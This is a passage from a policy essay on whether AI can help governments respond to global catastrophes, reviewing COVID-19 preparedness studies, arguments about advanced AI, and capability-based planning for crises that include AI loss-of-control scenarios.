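After Hurricane Melissa, Jamaica got satellite maps, money and relief workers from abroad. A global catastrophe might leave no unaffected country to send them. Suppose ten regions have 100 spare hospital beds each. If a disaster in one region creates 600 patients, the other nine can take the 500 it has no room for. If all ten have 600 patients at once, 5,000 people go without a bed, however well software allocates the 1,000 beds available.

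COVID-19 fell between these extremes. Some European Union countries took patients from overwhelmed neighbours, while governments around the world competed for vaccines and protective equipment (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*). Sharing was possible partly because waves peaked at different times in different places. In a similar pandemic, AI forecasts could help governments decide where to send spare staff, but they would help less if waves peaked everywhere at once.

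Suppliers could also fail together. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. A software company's staff are usually safe in another city during a local storm, but in a severe pandemic many could be ill just as every customer asks for help. If most governments used the same few models, they might also make the same mistake at the same time, and no country would have tried a better policy for the others to copy.

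### Mistakes that governments cannot correct

Forecasters can compare a flood forecast with the river's actual level within days and improve the model before the next season. Ord is concerned with mistakes from which humanity could never recover. Trial and error cannot help with those, and a nuclear launch is the clearest case.

Governments can correct some mistakes during a pandemic, but serious harm can occur before they do. If cases double every three days, a government that takes two weeks to notice a bad policy will face about 25 times as many cases as when the policy began. An AI system that is right on average may therefore be unsuitable when one error could be disastrous. An agency making such decisions should give more weight to the system's worst plausible error than to its average score.

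### Did better-prepared countries do better in COVID-19?

COVID-19 is the best recent test of whether government capacity helps in a worldwide emergency. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and on broader conditions such as infrastructure and government effectiveness. The United States ranked first on the index, but only 41st of 57 high-income countries on one age-adjusted measure of excess deaths.

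*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) estimated infections per person and deaths per infection in 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting for differences that governments can't easily change, such as age, altitude and season. Neither measure was meaningfully related to preparedness scores or government effectiveness.

Trust was more closely related to infections, which were lower where more people trusted the government and, especially, where more people said that most others can be trusted. Trust in other people explained 16.5% of the variation in infections, and trust in government explained 7.4%. If these relationships are causal, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 40%, and doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by about 13%. But trust was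 not related to deaths per infection, and low trust often goes with inequality and corruption, which may be the real cause of higher infections. The background factors in the study left about 60% of the variation in infections unexplained.

Ledesma and colleagues reached a different conclusion about preparedness, using 183 countries and this ratio:

Mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate

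A country with a ratio of 2 had twice as many deaths as its age structure suggests. Countries with higher GHS scores had slightly more excess deaths before the adjustment for age, but fewer after it. When income was also taken into account, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, where the world average ratio was 1.79.

Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for age and undercounted deaths, so they didn't miss this by ignoring either one. The two teams also used estimates from the same research institute. But they measured different outcomes, which could explain part of the disagreement. If preparedness cut infections by 10% and deaths per infection by 10%, total deaths would fall by 19%, which would be easier to detect than either change alone.

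The result that favours preparedness also depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. When Ledesma and colleagues used those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link between the overall score and deaths disappeared. Only the index's category for political, social and economic conditions still predicted fewer deaths. Two of the researchers, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, also wrote the index's 2021 report, so they had an interest in showing that it works.

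The link between preparedness and deaths can also change over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among Britain and the major EU countries, those with higher preparedness scores had more deaths per person early in the pandemic but fewer by July 2021. Better-prepared countries may have counted their early deaths more fully, and vaccines may have helped them later.

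The newest analysis suggests that the index mostly picks up differences between richer and poorer countries. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Within the advanced economies and within the emerging economies, the link was not statistically significant in most years. Splitting such a small sample makes a real effect harder to detect, but it also removes much of the effect of wealth.

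These studies are moderate evidence that broadly capable states lose fewer people, and weak evidence that a high preparedness score predicts success. They can't isolate the effect of AI, because its contribution would be far smaller than the differences between the datasets. If trust does reduce infections, though, a tool that speeds up testing but makes people afraid to come forward could do more harm than good.

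### Would much stronger AI change this?

Most AI tools that governments have used in disasters do one narrow task and learn from past cases. Forethought expects more advanced AI to provide "abundant cognition", meaning so much cheap expert analysis that governments could take on work that once required too many people. A contact-tracing app could tailor its advice to each person's circumstances. When new evidence contradicted an assumption, software could check every part of a national plan that depended on it. AI negotiators could explore thousands of possible agreements, which might help countries share vaccines instead of competing for them.

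Forethought also hopes that AI will forecast new dangers, screen orders for dangerous DNA and detect a new virus early enough to contain it. Forethought argues that even a small head start could matter, because a defence might be ready before the technology it is meant to stop. It acknowledges that some of these tools could also help a small group take power.

This is a serious objection to relying on evidence from ordinary disasters. An AI system that could reason about an unfamiliar virus from basic biology would depend much less on data from past epidemics than today's forecasting models do. However, Forethought lists promising uses but doesn't test how they perform in a crisis.

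In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their early tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. Many decisions in a catastrophe are also open-ended, such as when to close schools or which workers to vaccinate first.

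Medicine is their example of a bottleneck. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Trials can delay vaccines too. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days after the virus's genome was published in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. If AI had produced the design instantly, people would have got the vaccine only a few days sooner.

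Kapoor and colleagues ask whether such delays could be shortened by replacing some testing with computer simulations or by changing how regulators work. Companies and regulators had already shortened the usual process in 2020, partly by overlapping stages that normally follow one another. Much stronger AI could therefore change what is possible in a catastrophe, but governments will get little of the benefit if they wait until the emergency to reform trials, build factories and decide who can approve what.

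### Planning without a prediction

Capability-based planning is a way to prepare for an unprecedented event without predicting which one will come. It starts from what a government must be able to do across many possible crises. American defence and emergency planners already use it, and Mengesha and colleagues apply it to crises caused by AI, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system that escapes human control.

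They first build a varied set of scenarios, to keep planners from writing the same story many times. For each type of crisis, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations. The US government once used 15 scenarios for national planning, 12 of them about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

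They then rate each capability in each scenario on whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could put it in place in time without preparing, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score how effective it would be and how much harm it might do to others. They give no scenario a probability, so planners don't have to agree on which crisis is most likely.

The same method could help with ordinary and global disasters. This table gives a simplified, invented example of where four capabilities would help.

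| Capability | Coastal flood | New pandemic | Month-long power failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flood forecasts from a cloud service | Yes | No | No |
| Battery-powered radios | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trained reserve staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vaccine factory | No | Yes, with no substitute | No |

A government that wanted something useful in every scenario would start with reserve staff. One that mainly feared the worst case might start with the vaccine factory, though it helps in only one scenario. The flood forecasts could still be worth buying, but the government should justify them by how much they help with floods.

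In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated. If each of those 12 independently had a 95% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 54%. These results are illustrative, because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Even a ranking that leaves out probabilities depends on judgement, since a capability looks more useful if planners include more scenarios that need it.

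Planners also need to know which capabilities a country already has. Gandhi and colleagues propose measuring this with indicators of societal resilience, such as stocks of medicine, numbers of specialists and how quickly organisations fix software flaws. Their trial on Australia suggested that the country could improve its medical stockpiles and supply chains. But many of their sources were rankings, and a country can rank well and still be unprepared. For biological risks they relied partly on the GHS Index, whose ability to predict COVID-19 deaths is still disputed.
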